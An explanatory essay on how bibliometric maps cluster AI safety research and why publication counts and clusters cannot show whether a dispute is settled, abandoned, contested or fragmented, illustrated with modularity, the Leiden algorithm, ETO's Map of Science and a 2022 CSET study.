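# Maps of AI safety research and what they reveal about its disputes

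## What is a map of research, and when is a dispute settled?

A map of research is a diagram of a body of literature. Each point stands for a document, and the lines or distances between points show how closely the documents are related. The methods come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. A mapmaker starts with a corpus, the set of documents to map, and then chooses how to link them. Many maps use citations, drawing a line between two papers when one lists the other in its references. Other maps join papers that share an author, or place texts with similar wording near each other.

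In a corpus of six papers, A to F, suppose that A, B and C are all linked to one another by citations, that D, E and F are too, and that C also cites D. A diagram of these seven links would show two groups joined by a single line. Such groups are called clusters, and algorithms can find them in corpora far too large to draw by hand. A map of shared authors could look different. If one person wrote both A and F, it would put those two side by side, although neither cites the other. On the citation map, the line from C to D would look the same whether C borrowed a method from D or spent three pages attacking it.

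AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. Alignment research is the part of it that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Researchers publish in many different places. Some papers go through peer review at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Many appear first, or only, as preprints, which authors post online without waiting for review. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish reports on their own websites, and a lot of argument takes place on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. If someone raises an objection in a forum post and a company answers it in a report, a map built from conference and journal papers will miss the exchange.

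Maps of this kind show where the work in a field is going, but not the state of its arguments. A cluster can stop growing without anyone having answered its question. Words such as "settled" and "dead" encourage readers to confuse the two, because each word can refer to several different conditions.

### Five states of a dispute or a field

Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method, M, stops a chatbot from lying about its own mistakes. The question is *settled* if researchers in the field accept an answer and build on it. For example, five laboratories might find that M fails, and later papers might mention the failure in one line and test something else.

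Work on M is *quiet* if little of it appears, whatever the reason. If forty papers on M came out in one year and three in the next, work on M has gone quiet, but the numbers don't show why. It is *abandoned* if it went quiet because people stopped working on the question before answering it. This could happen, for example, if the company withdraws the chatbot everyone used for the experiments and the students who ran them graduate before anyone learns whether M works.

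A question is *contested* if researchers who engage with each other's work defend opposing answers. For example, one group might report that M halves the rate of lying. A rival group might then rerun the experiment and find that the chatbot has only learned to lie in vaguer words, and the first group might reply with new data. A field is *fragmented* if its groups work on related questions but have little contact and rarely cite each other. For example, computer scientists might study M as a matter of honesty while psychologists study the same behaviour as self-presentation, in different journals, with neither group reading the other's work.

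These words answer three separate questions, about how much work appears, whether people agree, and whether they engage with each other.

| State | Does much new work appear? | Do researchers agree? | Do they engage with each other's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, at least by building on the answer |
| Quiet | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Abandoned | No | They have no accepted answer | No longer |
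| Contested | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Fragmented | Sometimes | Unknown | Hardly |

A field can be in several of these states at once. It may be fragmented as a whole but contain both settled and contested questions. A settled question can also have a large literature, since hundreds of papers may use an accepted method without debating it.

The criterion in the engagement column has a history in philosophy. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, describes the philosopher Marcelo Dascal's view that a controversy exists only when people engage with each other, producing a body of texts that criticise and cite one another. On that view, the computer scientists and psychologists above have no controversy, even if their conclusions conflict. Vallverdú thinks the criterion is insufficient, because it is useful only after an analyst has correctly identified who takes part and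 how much weight they carry. It is still attractive to mapmakers because a map can record citations between opponents.

The column on agreement needs a threshold, since nearly every accepted answer has somebody who rejects it. *Desacordo racional e controvérsia científica* (Junges, 2013) sets out one from the philosopher Ernan McMullin. He defines a scientific controversy as a public and persistent dispute over a question of belief, which exists only where substantial parts of the scientific community see some merit on both sides. One stubborn dissenter is therefore not enough to keep a question contested. How large a "substantial part" must be is a matter of judgement, and it is hard to judge in a young field where the whole community on a given question may be a few dozen people.

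### How disputes end

McMullin's definition comes from *Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987), a collection of essays on how disputes end. The book, which grew out of a research programme that ran from 1978 to 1982, brought together philosophers, historians and scientists. It took four public disputes as case studies: whether Laetrile, a substance sold as a cancer treatment, had any effect; whether homosexuality is a disease; how strict workplace safety standards should be; and whether to use nuclear power. These cases all mix facts with ethics, money and politics. Companies and governments also have stakes in the answers to AI safety questions, so the book is a better guide to AI safety than a study of a dispute within one laboratory science would be.

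The contributors commonly use "closure" for the end of a dispute, however it ends. Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, complained that the ordinary term does not distinguish a final resolution from an ending that stops short of resolution or truth. Beauchamp also insisted that "closure is an outcome, not a process", so one can ask which process closed a given dispute.

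In Vallverdú's account, McMullin says a dispute can end in three ways. It ends in *resolution* when it is ended by epistemic factors, which bear on whether a claim is true. Junges lists experimental results, accepted theories and charges of inconsistency among them. It ends in *closure*, a term McMullin uses more narrowly than the other contributors, when non-epistemic factors end it, such as a new law that stops the argument. It ends in *abandonment* when everyone involved forgets it, often because the disputants have died. Vallverdú's example is the quarrel between the anatomists Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi over whether nerve cells are separate units or parts of a continuous net. It is an odd choice, because later microscopy did answer the question, largely in Cajal's favour. But it does show that a quarrel can end at one time and its question be answered at another.

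Vallverdú considers this scheme too simple and prefers Beauchamp's five types of closure. *Sound argument closure* corresponds to McMullin's resolution, in which one side has the better case and the evidence shows it. In *consensus closure*, the participants accept that the results so far are enough to end the matter, although no single argument is decisive. In *procedural closure*, people end the dispute by following steps they set beforehand. For example, a company can end an internal argument about releasing a model by releasing it once it passes a fixed list of safety tests, even if some of its researchers still disagree. *Natural death closure* is McMullin's abandonment, in which most of the people involved move on to newer problems and leave the old one unsolved. In *negotiation closure*, the parties make a bargain that suits their interests, scientific and otherwise. Vallverdú calls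 such a bargain arbitrary, even when specialists make it.

Some types of closure are easier to match to the five states than others. Sound argument and consensus both produce a settled question, since researchers accept an answer and can build on it. That answer may still be wrong, because being settled depends on what researchers accept, and consensus closure does not even require a decisive argument. Natural death produces an abandoned question. Procedure and negotiation are harder to place, because they can end the public argument without changing any participant's opinion. Researchers may then still disagree about a question they no longer debate in print.

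Vallverdú also describes the sociologist Allan Mazur's view that a public controversy closes once a political position has prevailed, whether or not the scientists have resolved their part of it. Wiebe Bijker, who studied the history of technology, described closure by redefinition, in which people decide that the original question was badly posed and replace it with another. Vallverdú's own addition is *mimetic closure*, in which one institution adopts another's conclusion without checking it. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate, and within 72 hours the authorities in Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow without running tests of their own. Counting those governments as three independent judgements would overestimate the evidence, and counting papers that repeat one result can lead to the same error.

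A closed dispute can also reopen. Several European governments banned saccharin under pressure from sugar interests, allowed it during the First World War, banned it again after the war, and allowed it again during the Second, because sugar ran short in both wars. Disputes about the same topic can also close differently in different places. Graham (1987), in *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions*, applied Beauchamp's types of closure to Soviet debates on medical ethics and doubted that any one method could work equally well across countries, periods and issues. In the early and middle 1970s, leading American and Soviet biologists even had different main worries about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. The Americans feared above all that a dangerous microbe might escape from a laboratory. A map that put both literatures in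 one cluster would be right about the topic but would hide that people were arguing about different things.

### Why publication counts are not enough

The dispute over vitamin C and cancer shows that it can be hard to say how a dispute ended, even when its whole history is known. From the early 1970s the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that doses of ten grams or more a day could control cancer or ease it. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Martin and Richards (1995), in a survey of how social scientists study controversies, give two accounts of how the dispute ended. The account they call positivist starts from the orthodox scientific view. In it, the trials refuted the claim and Pauling refused to accept the result. The constructivist account looks for social causes on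 both sides. In it, the Mayo researchers tested the vitamin according to their own assumptions about how a cancer drug should work, and the medical establishment then closed the dispute by denying Pauling a professional platform and blocking further trials. Martin and Richards use these accounts to illustrate the two approaches and do not choose between them.

Under both versions, a bibliometrician would expect fewer new trials of vitamin C after 1985. The positivists would say researchers stopped because they had their answer, while the constructivists would say they stopped because nobody would fund or publish the work. A yearly count of trials cannot show which explanation is right.

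A settled dispute and an abandoned one can have identical publication curves. Imagine two questions in AI safety, each with 40 papers in its first year, then 38, 20, 7 and 2. A convincing experiment answered one of them in the second year, and researchers moved on to problems that take the answer for granted. Researchers abandoned the other when a new type of model came out and everyone wanted to study that instead. Paper counts can't distinguish these cases because they measure only how many papers people write on a topic, and people may not write one because they are satisfied with the answer, have lost interest, or have lost their funding or job.

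A growing number of papers can also make a question look open when most of the relevant scientists regard it as closed. Martin and Richards mention dozens of studies that take the safety of adding fluoride to drinking water as proven and ask why some citizens still oppose it. These studies add to the literature on fluoridation without reopening the scientific question.

It is also hard to tell when a dispute has ended, as the history of continental drift shows. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1912. During the 1920s geophysicists objected that no known force could move a continent. At the end of the decade Arthur Holmes proposed that currents of hot rock inside the Earth might do it, but opponents replied that nobody could test the idea. Junges recounts that the argument flared up again in the early 1940s, when the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson attacked the fossil evidence.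 Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s. An observer in the 1930s could have mistaken a lull in the argument for a victory by Wegener's opponents, about thirty years before the dispute was settled in favour of drift.

A map records links between papers as well as counts of them, and the links may differ even where the counts are the same. In the imaginary case, papers on neighbouring topics might go on citing the convincing experiment as a premise, or what the sociologist Bruno Latour called a black box, while the abandoned question might disappear from reference lists. Whether real disputes behave like this is an empirical question. A map is useful for tracking disputes only if different states of a dispute leave different traces in the data.

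Elementary probability makes the test exact. Let the trace be any pattern in the map, such as a fall in papers or a run of later citations. Then

odds of settled against abandoned, after seeing the trace = odds before × (share of settled questions that leave the trace ÷ share of abandoned questions that leave it).

Suppose that the number of papers falls for eight out of ten settled questions and also for eight out of ten abandoned ones. The ratio of these rates is 1, so seeing the fall doesn't help an observer tell whether a question was settled or abandoned. Now suppose that papers on neighbouring topics keep citing work on six out of ten settled questions but only one out of ten abandoned ones. The ratio is 6, so an observer who started at even odds and sees these citations should put the chance that the question is settled at six in seven, or about 86 percent.

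The calculation has to be repeated for each pair of states, because citations between two camps could be very good at distinguishing a contested question from a fragmented field and still be useless for distinguishing a settled question from an abandoned one. The shares cannot come from the map. Researchers have to estimate them by studying disputes whose endings are known from other evidence, such as the historical record or the testimony of the people involved, and seeing what traces each kind of ending left in the literature.

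## How are papers sorted into clusters?

Mapmakers choose a corpus, link its documents, run a clustering algorithm, and label the clusters it finds. Two competent people can make different choices at each step and get different maps of the same field. How a dispute appears on a map therefore depends partly on these choices.

Several studies of AI safety research rely on the clusters in the Map of Science, an interactive map of the world's research literature. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs the map. Its corpus holds over 287 million articles from journals, preprint servers and similar venues, so it would normally exclude a post on LessWrong. ETO warns in its *Documentation* of the corpus that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete because its suppliers take time to add new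 work. This delay can make a growth curve drop at the end even if researchers are publishing as much as ever.

### Three ways to link papers by citation

*Direct citation* links two papers if one cites the other. *Co-citation* links them if a third paper cites both, and the link is stronger the more such papers there are. *Bibliographic coupling* links them if both cite the same work, and the link's strength is the number of references they share. Fano proposed bibliographic coupling in 1956 and Kessler made it popular in 1963, according to *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018). Small and Marshakova independently introduced co-citation in 1973.

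Suppose a seventh paper, G, is added to the six in the earlier example, and it cites A and D. G immediately has direct links to A and D. It is also coupled with C, because C also cites D. G has no co-citation links until a later paper cites it alongside another paper, but it does create a co-citation link between A and D, whose authors may never have heard of each other.

| Type of link | When can it place a new paper? | Can the link between two papers change later? |
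|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | On publication, if the paper cites something in the corpus | No |
| Bibliographic coupling | On publication, if another paper shares one of its references | No |
| Co-citation | Only once later papers cite it together with other work | Yes, with every new paper that cites both |

Papers can take a long time to be co-cited. *The Closer the Better* (2017) reports that most publications are never or almost never co-cited. This is a serious limitation in AI safety, where much of the literature is only a few years old. The data company Clarivate still used co-citation to find the 13,830 "research fronts" behind its *2025 Research Fronts Report* (2025).

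Co-citation is also better for showing whether a field is still active. If a mapmaker counts only the citing papers from a given period, a field that people stop citing gradually disappears from the co-citation network. Its coupling links don't change, as *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out, so a coupling map drawn in 2026 could still show every link between papers on a question that everyone abandoned in 2016.

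Large maps have mostly relied on direct citation, partly because it takes less computation. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) estimates that a database with about 600 million direct citations contained around 30 billion co-citation links and 100 billion coupling links. Direct citation also did best in a test of cluster accuracy by Klavans and Boyack (*Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, 2015). They took articles with at least 100 references, assuming that each surveyed one topic, and measured how well each method grouped an article's references into the same clusters. But those references are direct citations, so the test may favour direct citation.

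Direct citation may lose its advantage in small corpora. Earlier comparisons cited in *Granularity* suggest that coupling might be preferable for small or medium-sized sets of papers. A small corpus leaves out many of the works its papers cite, so some papers have no direct link to anything else in it, and direct citation cannot place them properly. Coupling usually can, as *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) notes, because two papers may share a reference outside the corpus. A map of a few thousand AI safety papers could have this problem.

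Mapmakers can also combine citations with text. Boyack and Klavans compared several methods on nine million biomedical documents and got the most accurate clusters overall from a hybrid of direct citation and text similarity, according to the summary in *Similarity-Weighted Leiden-CPM Clustering of a 7.4-Million-Node Biomedical Citation Graph* (2026).

### Scoring a division with modularity

A clustering algorithm needs a rule for telling a good division of the network from a bad one. The most popular rule is modularity, which compares the number of links inside clusters with the number that chance would put there. In the form that NetworkX's *modularity* function computes (NetworkX is a software library for analysing networks), the score is

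Q = sum over clusters of [L/m − γ(d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, and L is the number of links with both ends inside the cluster. The value d is the sum of the link counts of all the papers in the cluster, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. The resolution parameter γ (gamma) sets the weight of the second term. People very often leave it at 1.

The first term, L/m, is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The second is the share expected by chance. Cutting every link in half would leave 2m loose ends, d of them belonging to papers in the cluster. If we rejoined the ends at random, the chance that a given link had both ends in the cluster would be about (d/2m)².

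The six papers form two triangles joined by one link, so m is 7. Each triangle has three links inside it, and its papers have 2, 2 and 3 links, so d is 7. With γ at 1, each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, and Q is about 0.357. If all six papers went into one cluster, Q would be zero.

Two more links between the triangles would connect each paper to its counterpart in the other group. The network would then have nine links, every paper would have three, and d would be 9 for each triangle. Each triangle would contribute 3/9 − (9/18)², or about 0.083, and Q would fall to about 0.167, less than half its earlier value, although neither triangle would have lost a link. Some researchers treat a fall like this as a sign of growing consensus, but the new citations could also be attacks on the other group's papers.

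A high modularity score doesn't prove that the groups are real either, although Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) wrote in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a value above 0.3 or 0.4 is usually a clear sign that they are. Fortunato and Hric (2016) pointed out in *Community detection in networks* that even networks with links placed at random can have divisions with high modularity. An algorithm that searches through enough divisions of a random network will find some that score well by chance.

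Changing γ can change which division scores highest. For the two triangles joined by one link, the two-cluster division scores highest when γ is between about 0.29 and 2.33. Below that range, a single cluster of all six papers scores higher, and above it, splitting the triangles does. The mapmaker cannot determine the right value of γ from the formula.

### How the Leiden algorithm searches

Six papers can be divided into clusters in 203 ways, and twenty papers in about 52 trillion. No computer can score every division of millions of papers, so algorithms search for a good one by making small improvements.

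The Louvain algorithm, for many years one of the most popular, starts with each paper in its own cluster. It then moves papers one at a time into whichever neighbouring cluster raises the score most. In the two-triangle network, for example, moving C to join D, E and F would lower Q from 0.357 to 0.122, so the algorithm leaves C where it is. When no move raises the score, the algorithm shrinks each cluster to a single point and repeats the process on those points, until the score stops rising.

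Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a flaw in this procedure. Suppose a cluster consists of two groups of papers connected by a single paper. If the algorithm moves that paper elsewhere, the groups have no link left between them. They may still stay in one cluster, because no single paper would fit better elsewhere and the algorithm has no step for splitting a cluster. In their experiments, up to 25 percent of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16 percent were in separate pieces. On a map of a controversy, such a cluster could show two groups as one community even though neither cites the other.

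Traag and colleagues' replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step between moving the papers and shrinking the clusters. It breaks each cluster back into single papers and merges them again within the original cluster, but only where they are well connected. This can split a cluster into several parts, which the algorithm can then move separately. Traag and colleagues proved that every cluster it produces is connected. They also proved that repeated runs, each starting from the last result, end in a division where moving any group of papers out of its cluster would not raise the score, though this is not necessarily the best division overall.

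Leiden makes some of its choices at random, so two runs can give different results. Fortunato and Hric explain that a large network has a huge number of divisions with modularity close to the maximum, and that these divisions can differ greatly. One remedy, consensus clustering, is to run the algorithm many times, record how often each pair of papers ends up in the same cluster, and cluster the papers again using those frequencies.

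### The resolution limit

Modularity has another defect that no search algorithm can fix. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that merging two separate groups can raise the score if the groups are small compared with the network. They imagined a ring of 30 groups of five papers. Every paper is linked to every other paper in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. With γ at 1, the obvious division into 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs scores 0.888.

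The chance term causes this. In a big network, the number of links expected by chance between two small groups is less than one, so even a single link is more than expected, and merging the groups raises modularity. Suppose the two triangles are part of a larger network and each has one link to the rest of it. Merging them raises Q once the whole network has more than 32 links. Adding enough papers to the corpus would therefore change how the six papers are grouped, even if the added papers were on an unrelated subject.

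According to Fortunato and Barthélemy, groups this cleanly separated risk being merged if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links in a network of m links. An early version of CSET's clusters used a network of 1.4 billion citation links, which puts the threshold at about 26,000. A new subfield of alignment research with a few hundred papers would have far fewer internal links, so the algorithm could merge it with a neighbour at γ = 1.

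Raising γ makes the clusters smaller, but Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) showed in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones. When a network contains groups of very different sizes, no single value avoids both errors. AI research is probably such a network, since image recognition has a far larger literature than most safety topics.

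An alternative score, the Constant Potts Model (CPM), avoids the resolution limit. It replaces the chance term with γ times the number of possible pairs of papers in the cluster, so γ acts as a density threshold, which the mapmaker still has to choose. Two triangles have nine possible links between them. If only one of those links exists, CPM merges the triangles only when γ is below 1/9, however large the rest of the network is.

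People often choose γ to get the number or size of clusters they want. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), a test of whether language models can describe clusters, adjusted γ until the number of clusters roughly matched the number that human analysts had found. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, who built the early CSET clusters, tried 20 values in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021) and settled on one that gave an average size of several hundred papers. They describe their method as maximising modularity, but the value they chose, about 0.00016, would merge almost everything under the formula above, so it was presumably a CPM-style density threshold. The number of clusters on such a map is largely a design decision, so it is weak evidence of how many distinct topics science contains.

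### How ETO builds the Map of Science

ETO sets out its current procedure in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its research clusters:

1. It converts the title and abstract of each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text, and links articles whose embeddings are similar. It combines these links with direct citations to make one hybrid network.
2. It screens out articles that carry too little information. An article stays in if it cites at least ten others and is more than four years old. It also stays in if it cites at least one article, at least one article cites it, and it is more than 1,000 days old.
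3. It runs the Leiden algorithm five times from different random starting points. It then discards as "unstable" any citation link whose two articles landed in the same cluster in fewer than three of the five runs.
4. It runs the algorithm again on the articles and links that remain.
5. It deletes every cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moves those articles to whichever surviving cluster they have the strongest connection to.
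6. It attaches the articles that it screened out earlier in the same way.

The result is nearly 92,000 clusters, generally with hundreds of articles each. ETO reports that fewer than 1 percent of articles switch clusters from one run to the next.

The age rule in step 2 is odd because it keeps recent articles from helping to define the clusters, even if they have long reference lists and many citations. The wording is probably deliberate, since the Emerging Technology Observatory repeats it in a newer version of its *Documentation*, from July 2026. But "more than" in the first condition could be a slip for "less than", which would let in new papers that nobody has had time to cite. The version by Rahkovsky and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it had no age rule. An article needed only one reference and one citation to help define the clusters, and they attached the remaining articles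 afterwards.

If so, every AI safety paper published since March 2023 sits in a cluster that older papers defined. ETO last computed its clusters from scratch in 2025, in December according to the newer page, and March 2023 is 1,000 days before that. ChatGPT had been public for about four months at that point.

The stability filter in step 3 also removes some stable citations. By ETO's definition, it drops a citation between two articles even if they fall in different clusters in all five runs. The final run therefore uses a network that has lost most of the citations between clusters. This helps to explain why so few articles switch clusters, and it means that the map's sharp boundaries are partly a product of the filter. Citations between rival camps in different clusters are the kind that the filter would drop.

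In the earlier version, most citations crossed cluster boundaries. Rahkovsky and colleagues reported a mean modularity of 0.183 in their tests. With so many small clusters, modularity's chance term is close to zero, so if they used the usual γ of 1, only about 18 percent of citation links stayed inside a cluster. Similarly, an average of 24 percent of a review article's references fell in the review's own cluster. Two papers in different clusters may therefore belong to the same conversation. The modularity scores also varied very little between runs, which Rahkovsky and colleagues took as a sign of stability. This is weak evidence, because very different divisions can have nearly equal scores. ETO's later count of articles that switch clusters is a better test.

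Because a cluster must contain at least 50 articles, a question that only 40 papers address cannot have its own cluster, even if it is intensely disputed. In 2021, this minimum eliminated about 97,000 of 224,000 preliminary clusters, leaving 126,915.

Until December 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) sorted papers into clusters using citations alone. ETO explained in *Big changes to the Map of Science* that some of these clusters mixed very different subjects because one article happened to cite another. It added text to give clusters a clearer theme, but 51 percent of the articles have no available abstract and so provide little text. ETO also warns that the new clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones. Studies that used the old clusters therefore cannot be updated by looking up the same clusters today.

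Between full recalculations, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) adds new articles to existing clusters about once a month, generally to the cluster they cite most. It does not create new clusters or, with limited exceptions, move articles it has already placed, so a new line of research appears as growth in older clusters. The map will not record a research community's split into two camps because it shows the landscape at a single point in time, as ETO's *Documentation* of the map explains.

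### Reading a cluster's statistics and label

The Map of Science gives several statistics for each cluster, and some of their names are easy to misread. A cluster's *size* is the number of its articles from the past five years, so an old cluster with thousands of papers can be small. Its *growth rating* is a percentile, so a cluster at the 90th percentile grew faster over the past three years than 90 percent of the others. A cluster's rating can therefore fall even as it adds more papers each year, if the rest of science speeds up. *Extreme growth* is a forecast that the cluster will grow by at least 8 percent a year for the next three years. ETO makes this forecast only for clusters with at least 20 articles from the past 12 months.

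The map also shows the share of each cluster's recent articles that ETO's software classifies as AI safety research. Filtering the map for AI safety shows every cluster where that share is at least 10 percent, so as many as nine in ten of a cluster's recent articles may be about something else.

For years, ETO identified clusters only by a number and a list of key phrases. In April 2026 it added a readable title and a one-sentence summary for each. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, writes them from the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of ten core articles, those with especially many connections to the rest of the cluster. A second pass rewords the summary to keep its framing neutral. These labels make topics much quicker to find. But a summary written from ten titles can easily miss a minority view, and a neutral summary such as "research on method M for honest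 chatbots" would fit a cluster equally well whether its researchers agree about M or have disputed it for years.

### Clustering by text

Mapmakers can also group documents by their wording instead of by their citations. This lets them map forum posts, which often have no formal reference list, and add a paper to the map the day it appears. Jan Kirchner and colleagues used this method in 2022 to map writing on AI alignment.

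First, a language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that serve as coordinates in a space with that many dimensions. Texts on similar subjects get nearby positions. People cannot picture such a space, so mapmakers often reduce it to two dimensions, commonly with an algorithm called UMAP. UMAP finds each document's nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points on a flat surface so that neighbours stay close and other points stay apart. The user sets how many neighbours UMAP considers for each document, and a higher number favours the overall layout over fine detail.

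The last step is to divide the points into clusters, often with k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres.

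The number of clusters, k, is difficult to choose. If six documents lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, the squared distances to the centre of a single cluster add up to 100. With two clusters, centred on 2 and 10, the total is 4. With three, the best possible total is 2.5, and with six it is zero. Adding clusters can always lower the total until every document has its own, so analysts can't choose k by looking for the lowest total. A common rule of thumb is to stop where the improvement levels off, here at two. In real collections of documents, it seldom levels off so clearly, and analysts often pick a number that gives them clusters they can interpret. Clarivate's *Emerging Topics Research Area Schema*, for example, uses k-means to sort more than 10,000 topics into 25 categories, but k-means would have returned 25 categories even if the topics had been spread evenly.

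A text map may not be an independent check on a citation map, because some text embeddings are trained on citations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained SPECTER, a widely used model for scientific papers, on groups of three papers, so that it would place a paper closer to one it cites than to one it does not. SPECTER needs only a title and abstract to place a new paper, but the positions it assigns still reflect citation patterns in its training data. So if a SPECTER map and a citation map show the same two camps, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods. The current Map of Science is not an independent check on either kind of map, because it uses both citations and text.

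### Why distances on a flat map mislead

No more than three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance from one another. If four research topics are equally related, any flat map has to place some pairs closer together than others, and a reader may mistake the difference for a finding. The distortion is far worse with tens of thousands of clusters. ETO notes that showing the relations between its clusters exactly would take thousands of dimensions and that a flat map can only approximate them.

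ETO's layout program gives a somewhat different picture each time it runs, so ETO produces several and keeps the one that differs least from the rest. In the 2021 version, Rahkovsky and colleagues fed the program only each cluster's 20 strongest connections. They measured the strength of the connection from cluster A to cluster B as the share of A's links to other clusters that go to B. If A has 100 such links and 20 of them go to B, the strength is 0.2. If B has 1,000, the same 20 links give a strength of 0.02 in the other direction. B may therefore matter much more to A than A does to B, but the map can't show this because the distance between them is the same in both directions.

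UMAP has similar limits. It mainly preserves close neighbourhoods, so the size of a group of points, or the width of the gap between two groups, may mean very little. If an analyst runs k-means on the flat picture instead of the original embeddings, those distortions also affect the clusters. Citations are a better guide than the picture to questions such as whether two groups of safety researchers read each other's work. For each cluster, ETO lists the other clusters that cite it most often and those it cites most often.

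## What did Georgetown's studies find about AI safety research?

Researchers at CSET have measured AI safety research in two ways. Some looked for clusters on the Map of Science where it is common, and others trained software to recognise individual articles. Toner and Acharya (2022) took the first approach in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They described the field before ChatGPT, using a version of the map that no longer exists, so their results are now a historical record. But they were unusually open about their judgement calls, which show how a map can leave out a dispute.

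Georgetown's researchers defined AI safety as technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended behaviour in AI systems, and they looked for three kinds. *Robustness* research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, such as when someone attacks them. *Interpretability* research tries to make how a model works internally understandable to people. *Reward learning* research has systems learn what their goals should be, usually from people, instead of following goals their designers wrote down.

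Toner and Acharya then searched the map in four steps:

1. They listed 25 keywords, such as "adversarial example", "transparency", "human feedback" and "AI alignment". They left out "distributional shift", the term for a mismatch between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use, because researchers use it all over machine learning.
2. They selected every cluster where at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave them 42 clusters.
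3. They read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster and threw out 29 clusters that were mainly about something else, such as visual navigation, electronic health records or spelling correction. (One of the keywords was "error correction", which may be how the spelling papers got in.) Thirteen clusters remained.
4. They read a random sample of abstracts from each of the 13 and estimated what share of the cluster was relevant, with a margin of error of ten percentage points either way. They dropped clusters below 40 percent. Eight remained, with 15,197 papers.

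| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
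| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, learning from human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to teach robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Two clusters have two figures each because the main text of the brief gives a higher figure than the appendix. The gap between 81 and 56 percent is larger than the stated margin of error allows, and Toner and Acharya do not explain it. Both figures are above the 40 percent cut-off, so the cluster is included either way. But using the lower figures reduces the estimate for reward learning as a whole from 72 percent relevant to 63 percent. For robustness, the same weighted average is 92 percent.

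Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail. In a famous case, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and the software labelled it an ostrich. The largest cluster on this subject held 72 percent of the robustness papers and 29 percent of all papers in the eight clusters. Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of the topic might have led researchers to neglect related problems. That is plausible, but their keyword list also favoured the topic. It included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but not "distributional shift", so research on accidental failures was harder to find.

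Toner and Acharya also concluded that safety might make up less than 1 percent of AI research. Nearly 2,000 clusters consisted mostly of AI papers, and these held over 1.9 million papers in all. The eight safety clusters held about 0.8 percent of those papers. This figure includes some irrelevant papers and misses safety papers in other clusters. It also covers only three areas, so it would be too low if safety included fairness, for example.

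### Where the arguments were on the 2022 map

All three reward-learning clusters belonged to research on how people and robots interact. The most cited work in them was a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Reward learning matters to AI safety because goals are hard to specify, and Toner and Acharya knew of some researchers who worked on it for that reason. But much of the work in the clusters was done for other reasons, such as making robots respond better to individual users.

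Alignment researchers might argue about whether human feedback can ever convey what people want well enough to make a powerful system safe. This map would put their papers in a cluster with thousands about robots, and the cluster's growth would mostly reflect growth in robotics. Toner and Acharya warned that other papers on reward learning might be in a general cluster on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they would not have counted as safety research.

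They also left out a cluster of 548 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They judged 16 percent of it relevant but called the figure "especially tentative". Some of its papers examined how neural networks represent language, and Toner and Acharya found it hard to say which of these counted as interpretability. The exclusion was reasonable under their rules, but it makes their map less useful now because language models have since become the systems that safety researchers argue about most.

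The debate about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all appeared in a cluster of 1,268 papers that Toner and Acharya called a "grab bag". Its four most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast that machines would surpass human intelligence within decades; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about AI into technical problems; Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Toner and Acharya estimated that 41 percent of the cluster was relevant, just above their cut-off, but it did not qualify because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. They described it in an appendix instead.

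A rule meant to exclude irrelevant clusters thus removed the one where people argued about the field's premise. Even within that cluster, citations would be a poor guide to the argument. Toner and Acharya thought many papers probably cited *Mind Children* only for its remark that tasks hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa.

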